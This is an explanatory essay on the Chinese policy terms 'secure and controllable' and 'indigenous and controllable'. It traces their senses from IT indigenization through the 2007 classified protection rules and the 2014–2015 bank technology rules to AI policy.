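# "Secure and controllable" technology in Chinese AI policy and its roots in IT indigenization

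## What "secure and controllable" means, and the two readings of it

"Secure and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*) is a phrase in Chinese technology policy for equipment and software that users can trust and control. A related phrase, "indigenous and controllable" (自主可控, *zizhu kekong*), describes technology whose design and supply are under Chinese control. For artificial intelligence, Chinese leaders use "secure, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The older phrases developed alongside IT indigenization, the state's policy of replacing foreign computers, chips and software with Chinese ones.

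All three contain the adjective *kekong*, "controllable", but its meaning varies greatly between texts. The regulators who wanted "secure and controllable" technology in Chinese banks in 2014 were largely thinking of servers and software that would not leave a bank dependent on a foreign vendor. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping applied the same words to AI in July 2026 and also stressed that AI must always be under human control. Reducing dependence on foreign vendors does little to keep AI under human control, and vice versa. A model that a Chinese company trained on Chinese chips can still do things nobody asked it to do. Even if people can reliably shut a model down, it may run on processors that a foreign manufacturer could stop supplying. It therefore matters whether the AI phrase developed from the procurement phrase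 or only uses the same words.

### The Chinese words

*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a Chinese reader has to infer from context which is meant. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that in English, safety is about preventing harm in general, including harm from a faulty machine, while security usually implies an adversary. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous, and notes that *anquan* also covers the cybersecurity of AI models and the policing of politically sensitive content.

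Official usage can stretch *anquan* further. The Decoding China Project's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms, describes state security as essentially the protection of the Communist Party's hold on power, extending to culture and information. It bases this on the National Security Law of 2015, which defines security as a relative absence of threats to, among other things, the state's power to govern. But *anquan* does not always refer to regime survival. In a July 2024 document, the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, listing it just after food safety, drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public, not the content AI produces, which they dealt with elsewhere in the document.

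*Kekong* is easier to translate but harder to define. *Ke* means "can be" and *kong* means "control", and speakers can use the word, like the English "controllable", without saying who has control. What is being controlled is often vague too, because officials apply the word to nouns as broad as "technology". The *Lexicon* (2022) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy, comes closest to a general definition. In phrases such as "secure and controllable", it defines the adjective as referring to systems that "behave as expected and without outside interference". This definition covers both worries, since an AI model that pursues some goal of its own fails to behave as expected, and a server that its manufacturer can access is open to outside interference.

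The DigiChina entry is mainly about the digital yuan, the electronic currency of China's central bank, which is meant to offer its users "controllable anonymity". Mu Changchun, who directs the bank's digital currency institute, explained in 2021 that small payments are anonymous and large ones traceable. A person can open a wallet with only a phone number and spend up to 2,000 yuan at a time without the central bank learning their name. But Chinese phone numbers have to be linked to an identity document, so if the payments look like fraud, the bank can refer the case to the police, who can get the name from the phone company. DigiChina concludes that "controllable" here means control by a central authority and not by the individual, though a customer could take the word to mean the reverse.

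*Zizhu*, the other half of "indigenous and controllable", means roughly "being one's own master". Translators render it as "indigenous" or "independent". ATIP's *Cyber Security Research in China* (2015) describes a trend towards protecting IT systems with "independent and controllable core technologies". A country that is *zizhu* in this sense has more control over its technology. When *zizhu* describes a machine, though, it means "autonomous", which conflicts with *kekong* because an autonomous weapon, for example, leaves its operators with less control. A glossary by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes a paper that China submitted in 2022 to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In it, China proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones to keep them secure, reliable and controllable, the same three adjectives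 that leaders use for AI.

### Control over the supplier and control over the machine

On the supply-chain reading, technology is controllable when its user does not depend on a foreign supplier who could misuse that dependence. The supplier might spy through a backdoor (a hidden way for a maker or a government to enter, track or disable a product), switch the product off, or refuse to sell the next one. These dangers need different remedies. Inspecting the source code of an American database may reveal a backdoor, but a buyer who loses updates because of an export ban needs a substitute. A foreign firm may therefore be able to meet a demand for "secure and controllable" technology, but it cannot meet one for "indigenous and controllable" technology if that phrase is taken literally.

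Xi has used the word this way. Brookings' *China as a "cyber great power"* (2021) reports that Xi argues for adopting only foreign technology that is "controllable", and has declared that money cannot buy core technologies. DigiChina notes that the 2019 draft of China's Cybersecurity Review Measures, the rules for vetting sensitive technology purchases, used the concept "secure and controllable", which the final 2020 text replaced with "supply chain security". This is close to an official definition. The drafters may have regarded the two terms as equivalent, but they may also have wanted a narrower one, so the substitution supports the supply-chain reading without settling it.

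The system-control reading takes "controllable" to mean that people can direct, predict and stop the AI itself, whether or not its suppliers are foreign. The clearest statement of this reading is a definition of the opposite term, "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing and proposes one, under which an AI system is out of control when it does not operate according to the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. Either failure is enough, so a system that does its job perfectly but that nobody could stop would count as out of control.

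Even this definition doesn't settle how much control is enough. The glossary's author, the military lawyer Li Qiang, borrows two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system". A company that trains an AI agent and plans its work would then have overall control, whatever the agent does from minute to minute, but would have effective control only if it had ordered each act. The glossary also counts as "loss of control" a case in which terrorists learn from a chatbot how to build a chemical weapon. In that case the chatbot has done what its users asked, but the state has failed to control dangerous knowledge.

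Engineers outside China also leave open who holds control. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, describes in some detail how an outside controller observes an AI system's state, changes that state and takes over from the system, and how to test whether this works. The controller may be a human or another external agent, and the specification expressly does not presuppose who is in charge. An engineer can leave that question to the customer, but it is mainly what readers of a government's policy want to know.

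Sheehan makes the strongest case against taking "controllable" at face value in the AI formula. Senior Party leaders spoke for years of AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judges that the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI more than to the technical safety of the systems. Sheehan does not go through the speeches behind this inference. Sheehan also does not think this meaning lasted, and most of the article describes how Chinese scientists, and then officials, came to worry about AI that people cannot control. If that is right, the same adjectives changed their meaning, and a reading that fits a 2018 speech may not fit one from 2026.

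Resemblance to foreign safety language does not settle which reading applies either. *Decoding China Dictionary* (Bandurski, Drinhausen and colleagues, 2025) shows that Chinese officials often adopt international terms, such as "democracy" and "human rights", and give them a meaning that suits the Party. It also counts AI safety among the fields where China's leadership makes efforts that are not repressive, so its warning is a reason to check what "human control" means in a given text, not to assume that the term is empty.

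### Control of content and control of networks

Two further senses of "controllable" appear in the same documents. One is political control of what an AI system writes. The Tsinghua glossary quotes official guidance on "guardrails", filters that check a large model's inputs and outputs, and one stated purpose is the "controllability" of generated content. According to *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's national standards for generative AI reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Party finds objectionable, and they impose strict procedures for labelling and sampling both training data and outputs. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and calls key aspects of the state's view of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". In practice this sense overlaps with system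 control, because a developer can use much the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent or from discussing the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

The other reading is ordinary cybersecurity, where the danger is an intruder. In *General Secretary Xi Jinping's Introduction to Important Ideology Regarding China as a Cyber Powerhouse*, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the country's internet and data, warns of hackers who break into critical systems and take control of them. These hackers may have no connection to the supplier, so replacing an American router with a Chinese one helps only if the Chinese one is harder to break into. Some Chinese technical writing treats controllability as a basic property of secure information. Alibaba Cloud's *Computer Security*, a post on the company's site for developers, lists it with confidentiality, integrity,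 availability and auditability, and defines it as control over how information flows within an authorised area. One developer's post is weak evidence, but it suggests that a Chinese engineer could write *kekong* without thinking of foreign vendors or runaway AI.

### Four questions

The adjective "secure and controllable" does not specify who is to have control, over what, against which danger, or how compliance is tested. A reader has to work these out from the rest of the document, and the answers differ across the four senses.

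| Sense | Who has control | Over what | Against which danger | A likely test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | The Chinese buyer, or the state behind it | Equipment, code and their continued supply | A supplier that spies, disables or withholds | Review of purchases; origin of parts and code |
| System control | Human operators | The behaviour of the AI | An AI that departs from what people intended | Trials of oversight, override and shutdown |
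| Content | Regulators, through the provider | What the AI produces | Politically unwelcome output | Sampling of training data and answers |
| Cybersecurity | The owner of the network | Access and the flow of data | Intruders | Attack drills; access records |

The last question is often the most revealing, because somebody has to design a test and pay for it. An official can call for controllable technology without specifying which sense is meant, but an inspector has to check something in particular. A checklist that covers where the chips come from is about supply, regardless of its preamble. A missing test is also informative. For the digital yuan, the first three answers are clear, since the central bank is to have control over users' anonymity to guard against crimes such as money laundering and tax evasion. On the fourth, DigiChina found that officials had put more effort into justifying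 the control than into describing how anyone would oversee it.

### How a phrase becomes policy

The exact wording matters because the Communist Party governs partly through set phrases, called *tifa* (提法), or "formulations". In China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012), the journalist Qian Gang describes them as political signals that the Party always uses deliberately. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, explains that leaders argue over a formulation in private, publish it once they have at least the appearance of agreement, and expect officials to repeat it word for word to show loyalty. A change in wording signals a change in policy, and officials' silence can be a sign of resistance.

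Wang traces how the phrase "integrated approach to development and security" entered Chinese policy. In 2014 Xi began to argue in speeches that the Party should weigh security equally with economic growth, and he tried out several phrasings. The Party's main documents from the next two years still put development first. A Central Committee meeting adopted the phrase only in 2020, and it then went into the five-year plan. Chinese newspapers used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. It now also appears in Article 3 of China's Cybersecurity Law as amended in October 2025, according to JETRO's Japanese translation, *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026). Below the laws, technical standards such as those for generative AI turn general aims into requirements that a company can meet or fail, but CSET thinks it unclear how far Chinese AI companies will follow them.

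Counting words is a poor way to track such a phrase. Many analysts emphasized that "security" appeared 54 times in the 2017 Party Congress report and 91 times in the 2022 report, but Wang objects that frequency within a single document doesn't show a formula's standing. China Media Project's *Buzzword Babble* (2022) adds that such counts combine largely unrelated uses of a word. The problem is worse with *kekong*, since a count would combine its uses for digital wallets, bank servers and autonomous weapons.

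The theory that a change in a set phrase signals a change in policy fits the "controllable" terms rather loosely. In November 2016 Zhao Zeliang, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, equated "indigenous and controllable" with "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信, a wording that Chinese laws sometimes use instead) and "secure and reliable", according to *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law*, an account by the American technology industry group USITO. Zhao had a motive for blurring the terms, since he was trying to persuade foreign companies that none of them was a trade barrier, and USITO reports that the companies remained worried. Still, if the regulator's own official treats the terms as interchangeable, a switch from one to another is weaker evidence of a new policy than a change in one of Xi's own formulas would be. Shared wording is also weak evidence that the AI formula came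 out of the procurement rules, because *kekong* ("controllable") is an ordinary adjective that a drafter could pick up anywhere. Showing that connection would take something more specific, such as the same agency writing both or a test carried over from one to the other.

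## The 2007 classified protection rules for information systems

On 22 June 2007 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, and three other agencies issued rules under which a product's security depends partly on its maker's nationality. The rules govern the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (等级保护, also translated as "classified protection"), which has organisations rank their computer systems in five levels by how much harm damage to them would cause. DigiChina's *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007) lists the other issuers as the state bureaux for secrecy and for encryption, and the State Council's office for informatization, the official term for spreading computers and networks through the economy and government. The rules use neither "secure and controllable" nor "indigenous and controllable", but Article 21 turns much of the supply-chain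 reading of those terms into a test for purchasing products.

DigiChina's *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System* (2004) recounts that the State Council ordered tiered protection for computer systems in 1994 and left the Ministry of Public Security to work out the tiers. The Opinions set out five tiers and a plan to introduce them over about three years, and the rules followed in 2007. Marro, in the *China Business Review*, connects foreign companies' later complaints about "secure and controllable" technology with this scheme, which they felt reduced their market share.

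### Five levels, and what changes at the third

An operator grades its own system by how important it is to national security, the economy and social life, and how much harm would follow if someone damaged it. If a ministry supervises the sector, that ministry approves the grade. A national expert committee reviews any proposed grade of four or five. For grade two and above, the operator must also file with the local police, who have ten working days to issue a certificate or send the grade back as wrong.

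| Level | Harm if the system is damaged | Outside oversight | Required testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to the rights of citizens or organisations only | None specified | No fixed interval |
| 2 | Serious harm to those rights, or harm to social order or the public interest | Guidance | No fixed interval |
| 3 | Serious harm to social order or the public interest, or harm to national security | Police inspection at least yearly | At least yearly |
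| 4 | Especially serious harm to social order or the public interest, or serious harm to national security | Compulsory supervision, with police inspection at least every six months | At least every six months |
| 5 | Especially serious harm to national security | A body that the state designates | According to special security needs |

National security first appeared in the definitions at level three, and the rules about suppliers also began there. The operator of a level-three system had to give the police a diagram of the system and a list of its security products, with their certificates and sales licences. It also had to hire a Chinese-owned testing body and buy security products that met Article 21. An operator that wanted to keep a foreign firewall therefore had a reason to grade its system at level two, and reviews by ministries and police were the main check against grading a system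 too low.

The scheme was meant to reach well beyond government offices. From July to October 2007 the four agencies ran a national campaign to grade important systems, and their notice covered telecoms and broadcasting networks, internet providers, railways, banks, customs, airlines, power companies, insurers and many ministries. A bank or power company whose failure could seriously disturb social order would belong at level three, though the notice did not put every organization it covered there.

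### The six conditions of Article 21

Article 21 applies to "information security products" in systems at level three and above. The first condition in the Chinese text is that the company that develops and makes the product must have investment from Chinese citizens, Chinese legal persons or the state, or be under state control. The company must also be an independent legal person inside China. The article sets no minimum share for private Chinese investors, so a joint venture with a modest Chinese stake might qualify under a literal reading. Article 22 is stricter about testing bodies. It excludes investors from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan and allows only Chinese citizens on the staff.

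A firm's nationality is hard to establish in this industry. *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* describes "hybrid" firms that have their headquarters and main business in China but rely on foreign money and foreign leadership. An American citizen founded SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, with mostly Taiwanese engineers and venture capital from Silicon Valley. Ding is writing about innovation policy, but an official applying Article 21 to a hybrid firewall maker would also find it hard to determine the firm's nationality.

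The next condition is that the product's core technology and key components have "our country's indigenous intellectual property" (我国自主知识产权). This condition applies to the product itself, but only to who owns the rights in it, so a poorly written firewall can meet it if a Chinese company wrote the code. The Measures don't define "core" or "key", so it is unclear whether a device that runs Chinese software on an imported processor would qualify.

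The product's maker and its main business and technical staff must also have no criminal record, and the company must declare that it has not deliberately left or installed vulnerabilities, backdoors or Trojans (malicious programs disguised as harmless ones). Article 21 does not provide for a code inspection to verify this. A company can sign the declaration honestly even if its product has many accidental vulnerabilities, and one that had built a backdoor on its government's orders would presumably sign it anyway.

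The product must also pose no danger to national security, social order or the public interest, a condition broad enough to let officials reject almost any product. Finally, a product in the state's certification catalogue needs a certificate from the national certification body. Certification is the only one of the six conditions that clearly requires a technical examination.

A foreign company could in principle meet four of these requirements: the clean record, the declaration, the absence of danger and the certificate. The requirements on ownership and intellectual property shut it out. There is a case for testing the maker in this way. No laboratory can prove that a complicated product contains no backdoor, so a buyer has to trust somebody, and Chinese authorities can question or punish a Chinese manufacturer far more easily than one in California. But ownership is a poor guide to how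 well the product keeps out an ordinary intruder, so the certificate has to establish that.

The article covers only security products, so a foreign server or database could still be used in a level-three system if it met the general state rules. Two other provisions extend the preference for Chinese products. Article 37 bars the use of foreign encryption products to protect graded systems and requires approval for imported equipment with encryption functions. Neither rule is limited to level three. Under Article 28, operators of systems that hold state secrets should in principle choose domestic security products. The sanctions are mild. An operator that buys the wrong product is ordered to correct it, then warned and reported to its superiors with a recommendation to discipline those responsible. The Measures themselves contain no fine, and the supplier faces no penalty.

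### Indigenous innovation

The ownership conditions were new in 2007. The agencies had issued a trial version seventeen months earlier, and DigiChina's *Information Security Multi-Level Protection Management Rules (Trial)* (2006) already contains five levels and the same inspection intervals for levels three and four. It sets no conditions on who owns a product's maker or intellectual property. Operators only had to choose products that complied with state rules and suited the system's level.

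The trial version is dated 17 January 2006. Nine days later the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a decision on strengthening "indigenous innovation" (自主创新, *zizhu chuangxin*) to carry out a science and technology plan through 2020. A policy collection from 云南省科技厅 (2007), the science department of Yunnan province, records that central agencies drew up 99 sets of implementing rules. Ding reports that the plan aimed to cut China's dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent. More precisely, the measure is technology imports as a share of combined spending on those imports and on research and development, and it does not cover security. To meet the target, China would have to spend 70 yuan on research and development for every 30 yuan it spent on imported technology.

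Officials and scholars disagreed about what "indigenous" required. On a narrow view, it meant ending reliance on foreign suppliers for critical technology. A broader view allowed Chinese firms to absorb and rework imports. Ding quotes the policy scholar Liu Xielin, who told *Science* in 2010, "We don't say that 'indigenous' means developed by China alone." Local governments with large foreign employers had reason to prefer the broader view.

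At the end of 2006 the science ministry, the planning commission and the finance ministry issued trial measures for accrediting "national indigenous innovation products", which were to be listed in catalogues and favoured by public buyers. IP Dragon (2009), a blog on Chinese intellectual property, quotes the accreditation principles, under which a product "must have Chinese intellectual property and proprietary brands". Article 21 contains a similar intellectual-property condition. The similarity and the dates suggest that the police ministry took the criterion from industrial policy, but they do not prove it, because a preference for Chinese equipment in sensitive networks was already several years old.

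### The first uses of the two phrases

The phrases "secure and controllable" and "indigenous and controllable" both go back at least to a directive of 7 September 2003, usually known as Document 27. The National Informatization Leading Group, then the top body for computer policy, wrote it, and DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Strengthening Information Security Protection Work* (2003) gives the text in Chinese and English. A ministry paper or technical journal may well have used the phrases earlier, but Document 27 is a central directive, and the one that ordered officials to continue building the protection scheme.

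The two phrases appear in adjoining paragraphs and both concern control of equipment, but they apply to different kinds of equipment. The Leading Group wanted more research into "secure and controllable" (安全可控) technologies for imported IT products, and it wanted "indigenous and controllable" (自主可控) equipment gradually to make up most of what basic networks and important systems used. In 2003, then, China might make foreign goods "secure and controllable" by studying and securing them, until "indigenous and controllable" goods eventually replaced them. This wording is stronger evidence on whether the terms differed than the later remarks of officials who treated them as synonyms.

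Thirteen months earlier, the same Leading Group had told agencies to give preference to domestic equipment and software that met the standards. The stated purpose in DigiChina's *National Informatization Leading Group Guiding Opinions concerning Our Country's E-Government Construction* (2002) is to drive the growth of China's information industry, and the text uses neither phrase nor the word *kekong*. Document 27, a directive about security, strengthened the preference by requiring state-funded IT projects to use domestic products in line with the Government Procurement Law. At least some of the policy later described in terms of control began as support for local manufacturers.

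Security officials also had reason to worry. According to Lee (2022), in *Cyberspace Governance in China*, firms from developed economies, especially American ones, made almost all the technology in Chinese networks before the 2000s. Even the system that filters traffic at China's borders used American equipment, notably from Cisco. DigiChina's *2006-2020 National Informatization Development Strategy* (2006) dates the national informatization strategy to 19 March 2006. In the Chinese text, 新华社's *2006—2020年国家信息化发展战略* (2006), which the Xinhua news agency released that May, the leadership admitted that China mainly imported its core technology and key equipment, and called for research into finding vulnerabilities and backdoors in IT products. One sentence of the strategy combined security language with industrial policy. It listed "indigenous and controllable key equipment" beside processors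 and system software in a programme for indigenous innovation, which aimed to gain the initiative in industrial development.

### The dispute over compulsory certification

Foreign governments most strongly opposed certification, the condition that their companies could in principle meet. In 2007 China notified the World Trade Organization that it planned compulsory certification for thirteen kinds of information-security product, including firewalls, secure routers, secure databases and the operating software of smart cards. From May 2009, sellers would need a certificate to sell these products in China. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected. Their companies feared having to give source code and encryption details to Chinese laboratories, and the governments argued that other countries did not impose such certification on ordinary commercial sales.

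China partly gave way in April 2009, when it postponed the certification requirement to 1 May 2010 and limited it to government procurement. A foreign company could then sell an uncertified firewall to a private Chinese firm. But the concession did not amend Article 21, so a private firm running a level-three system still had to check for the certificate. Companies that wanted government customers still worried about their source code. Separately, in January 2011, President Hu Jintao promised in Washington that China would stop linking its innovation policy to preferences in government purchasing. This undercut the product catalogues but did not affect the protection scheme's ownership rule, which was justified on security grounds.

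### The 2019 revision

New technical standards, widely called MLPS 2.0, took effect on 1 December 2019 and extended the scheme to cloud computing, mobile networks, connected devices and industrial control systems. The Cybersecurity Law had by then given the scheme a statutory basis. The revision replaced the standards but not the 2007 Measures, so the ownership conditions formally remained in force. The main new standard, GB/T 22239-2019, contains no ownership test, but it requires operators to ensure that their security products comply with the relevant state rules, which include Article 21 of the Measures.

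The police ministry had meanwhile drafted a new regulation for the whole scheme, which it published for comment in June 2018. The draft dropped the conditions on Chinese ownership and intellectual property. Operators at level three and above would instead have to choose products suited to their system's level, commission specialist testing of products used in important parts of the system, and submit purchases that might affect national security to a state review. The ministry had not finalised the draft when the new standards took effect.

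## The 2014 bank technology rules

In 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) extended supply-chain tests like those of 2007 from security products to almost everything a bank's computer department buys. It wanted about three-quarters of banks' information technology, including laptops and cash machines, to be "secure and controllable" by 2019. It included supply in its definition of the phrase and attached a catalogue of requirements that a bank could check product by product.

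### American machines in Chinese banks

The Chinese computer industry used "IOE" as shorthand for the banks' dependence on IBM's minicomputers, Oracle's databases and EMC's high-end storage, all from American suppliers. Some banks were gradually trying out domestic replacements for all three, according to *The wave of nationalization of banking information system*, a Chinese press report reprinted by Alibaba Cloud. Banks had few alternatives for the largest machines. In the New York Times' *New Rules in China Upset Western Tech Companies* (2015), Jeffrey Yao of the research firm IDC estimated that 90 percent of the high-end servers and mainframes in China still came from multinationals.

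In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how American agencies spied abroad. The lawyer Mark Schaub thinks the bank rules were at least partly a response to PRISM, the programme through which the agency collected data from American internet companies. According to Reuters' *US questions China at WTO on banking technology restrictions* (2015), another disclosure was that American agencies had planted code in exported technology. This gave banks a more direct reason to distrust American servers, because PRISM did not depend on equipment inside Chinese banks.

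Chinese experts also worried that suppliers might stop providing services. "If the others stop services, what do we do?" Zuo Xiaodong, vice president of the China Information Security Research Institute, asked the New York Times. He cited Windows XP. Many Chinese companies and local governments had to scramble when Microsoft ended support for the system, though Microsoft had not spied on anyone or acted in bad faith.

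### Document 39

On 3 September 2014, the CBRC issued Document 39 with the state planning commission and the ministries of science and industry. The planning commission and the science ministry had also helped set up the accreditation of "indigenous innovation products" in 2006. KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015) describes the document as a medium- to long-term policy to speed up the use of domestic technology in banking.

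Document 39 defined secure and controllable technology as technology that meets banks' information-security needs and whose technology, outsourcing and supply-chain risks are controllable. The definition is partly circular, but it names three specific risks, which the lawyers Chen, Han and Zhang explain. Technology risk includes the danger that a bank can no longer identify, monitor and control problems in the products it uses. Outsourcing risk arises when a bank relies so much on contractors that it loses its own skills, suffers interruptions or leaks data. Supply-chain risk is the danger that a bank's systems will fail because a closed supply channel or intellectual property restrictions prevent it from getting repairs, support or upgrades.

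Technology risk best fits the system-control reading, since it concerns whether the bank's own staff understand their machines and can correct them. But KPMG attributes the difficulty to closed-source products, whose code only the maker can read, so the remedy again depends on the supplier. Document 39 also aimed to keep banks from concentrating their key infrastructure and services too heavily. A bank that replaced IBM entirely with Huawei would have switched to a Chinese supplier but would still depend on one company.

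The bank rules kept the older distinction between the two phrases. According to the Chinese edition of KPMG's report, the rules' aims included making information technology "secure and controllable" and important systems "indigenous and controllable". Document 27 had made a similar distinction in 2003. KPMG's English edition renders the second aim as systems that the organisation can control independently. This puts the bank in control, though the Chinese phrase does not specify who should have it. The central bank used both phrases in guidance on mobile finance in January 2015. According to the China Securities Journal (2015), it wanted banks to make mobile finance more "secure and controllable" by preferring "indigenous and controllable" products and encryption algorithms.

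### Document 317 and its catalogue

On 26 December 2014 the CBRC and the industry ministry issued Document 317, which turned the definition into requirements for particular products. The regulator did not publish it at first, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow noted, and the New York Times worked from a copy that foreign companies had obtained. By KPMG's count, the catalogue divided bank technology into 10 categories and 68 subcategories. Each entry had its own requirements, tasks for the year and evaluation method.

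Some equipment, such as firewalls and wireless network devices, had to have "indigenous intellectual property". Chen Li-ling (2015), in a newsletter of a trade-law centre at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, explains that Chinese citizens, companies or other bodies had to own the rights and be able to exercise them independently. Alternatively, they could hold non-exclusive rights if they could use them long-term and build on the technology without restriction. A Chinese firm with a permanent, unrestricted licence to a foreign design might therefore qualify. This fits the broader view of "indigenous" from the 2000s, which allowed for reworked imports.

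For most computing and networking equipment, the vendor also had to hand over source code, the human-readable version of a program. Chen Li-ling specifies that vendors had to file it with the CBRC's technology department. A filed copy could reveal a backdoor only if someone read the code and checked that the product a bank received had been built from it. The copy might also help a bank maintain a system after its supplier withdrew, if the bank had the legal right to use it.

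The supply chain had to be "controllable", which the law firm King & Wood Mallesons thought might mean greater use of local vendors. Vendors also generally needed research and service centres in China. The New York Times reported that the rules also required hardware to have "ports" through which Chinese officials could manage and monitor the data it processed. The newspaper called these ports back doors. Chinese officials feared that American agencies already had this kind of access.

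The requirements differed widely by product, as the accounts by Chen Li-ling, Reuters and KPMG show:

| Product | Requirement or task for 2015 |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | All must comply, with indigenous intellectual property |
| Wireless network equipment | Indigenous intellectual property |
| Servers, desktops and laptops | All new purchases must comply |
| Tablets and smartphones | Half of new purchases must comply |
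| Mainframes, minicomputers, operating systems and databases | Research into alternatives |
| Technical services | Secure and controllable tools, but no intellectual property test |

"Servers" in the third row presumably means ordinary PC servers, which the catalogue listed separately from mainframes. KPMG explains that the regulator wanted banks to begin with mature products, such as network devices, storage and cheaper servers. This order reflected the availability of substitutes more than the level of risk, since a fault in the mainframe that holds a bank's accounts would do more harm than one in a laptop. However, there was a good reason to leave core banking systems until later, because replacing them is itself risky.

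In the longer run, banks were to replace high-end machines with clusters of ordinary servers that used open-source software and x86 processors. Intel and AMD, both American, make nearly all x86 processors, so a bank that followed this advice would depend less on IBM but could still depend on an American chipmaker.

### The arithmetic of 75 percent

Document 39 required each bank to increase its use of secure and controllable technology by at least 15 percent a year from 2015, until it reached at least 75 percent in 2019. If the increase is in percentage points, five annual increases of 15 points would take a bank from zero to 75 percent. If the rule instead meant 15 percent growth over the previous year's share, a bank would have to start at about 37 percent to reach 75 percent after five increases.

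Chen Li-ling points out that the rules did not explain how to calculate the share. If the share were based on the number of machines, a bank with 1,000 machines, including 20 mainframes that hold its accounts, could reach 75 percent by replacing 750 desktops and keeping every mainframe. If it were based on cost, the mainframes could matter much more. The separate targets for each category reduced this problem.

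The pace was also less drastic than it sounds. For 2015, the application targets mainly covered new equipment, according to KPMG's Chinese edition. If a bank replaced a sixth of its machines each year and bought only compliant ones, about 83 percent of its machines would be compliant after five years, without any being retired early.

Banks also had to spend at least 5 percent of their annual technology budgets on research into secure and controllable systems, and to file a plan with the regulator by 15 March 2015. In an annual self-assessment, they recorded how many devices they had, who made them and which country the makers came from. The question about country suggests that the regulator cared about more than how well the devices worked.

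### An Oracle database under the tests

Even if an Oracle database for customer accounts met all of a bank's ordinary security needs, its approval under Document 317 would also depend on things outside the product. Oracle would have to file source code with a Chinese government office, and the New York Times reported that many foreign companies were unwilling to do so because of concerns about intellectual property, security and sometimes US export law. If the catalogue's entry required indigenous intellectual property, Oracle would need to give a Chinese partner broad and lasting rights to build on its code. Oracle could open a research centre in China fairly easily, but it could not guarantee a "controllable" supply of upgrades because the US government might forbid it to deliver them.

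The database could therefore fail even if it had no technical flaws. The bank could probably still have kept it in 2015, because databases were then mainly a subject for research.

On 12 February 2015 the CBRC relaxed the tests. KPMG reports that the regulator made source code filing negotiable, including for databases and mainframes. Suppliers of software bundled with hardware now needed only to prove its legal origin or their rights in it. The CBRC stated that banks did not necessarily have to consider a product's nationality. Oracle's chances would have improved considerably, though the question of continued supply remained.

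Lawyers disagreed about whether this kind of control amounted to localisation. Chen and colleagues argued that foreign manufacturers could provide it by sharing intellectual property, forming joint ventures or opening technical centres in China. They cited IBM's decision to work with a local partner and release much of its chip technology. Schaub expected that "controllable" would mean localisation in practice. The February clarification supports Chen and colleagues on the wording of the rules, but a bank that had to report each maker's country could reasonably conclude that buying Chinese products was safer.

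### Objections and the Chinese defence

Foreign business groups complained about the rules in January 2015 to the Party's leading group on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping headed. Hughes (2015) reported in *Global push aims to change China's mind on bank rules* that by March the United States had won the support of Japan and the European Union. The United States also raised the rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to Reuters, it asked in its filing, "Could China explain what 'controllable' means?" It also asked whether "indigenous" software was software written mainly by Chinese nationals, written in China or copyrighted there.

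The US Trade Representative's *2015 Section 1377 Report* argued that the rules might breach several WTO agreements, including China's duty to treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones. Chen Li-ling found this plausible but thought the definition of indigenous property was too vague for a firm verdict. China could have pleaded national security, which the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade accepts as a legitimate aim. But Chinese banking law charges the CBRC with keeping banks sound and maintaining public confidence in them, and no one had tested whether financial security would also count.

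USCIB (2015), an American business association, and 30 other groups argued in a letter of 13 April that the rules would make Chinese networks less secure by limiting banks' choice of technology. The signatories represented many of the companies that stood to lose sales, but their argument has force when the threat is intruders, since the best available firewall may be foreign. It is weaker when the threat is a supplier's withdrawal, because even the best firewall needs updates. The German industry association Bitkom went further and predicted that foreign companies would be almost completely excluded from the market for bank technology. That prediction was hard to reconcile with the February clarification, although companies had reason to doubt that banks would act on it.

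China told WTO members that rapid technical change and financial reform had created new challenges for banks, and that its measures followed international practice. ECIPE's *Local content requirement for the commercial market* (2015) records China's claim that many countries protect their banks in the same way. Zuo denied that the policy was meant to eliminate foreign companies. Other Chinese experts pointed out that political opposition in Washington had largely kept Huawei and ZTE from selling telecoms equipment in the United States. The comparison is fair evidence that Americans also distrusted foreign suppliers, but Document 317 covered whole classes of products rather than just two companies.

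### The suspension

The CBRC and the industry ministry suspended Document 317 in a notice dated 13 April 2015, which they sent directly to local regulators and banks. Three days later, Zhao Zeliang of the Cyberspace Administration explained the decision to foreign trade associations. According to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, Zhao said parts of the guidelines were "not in line with China's national principles and positions" and needed revision. He added that the government would still require the CBRC to improve security in banking. The notice has the same date as the letter from the 31 associations, so the preceding months of pressure are a more likely cause of the suspension than the letter.

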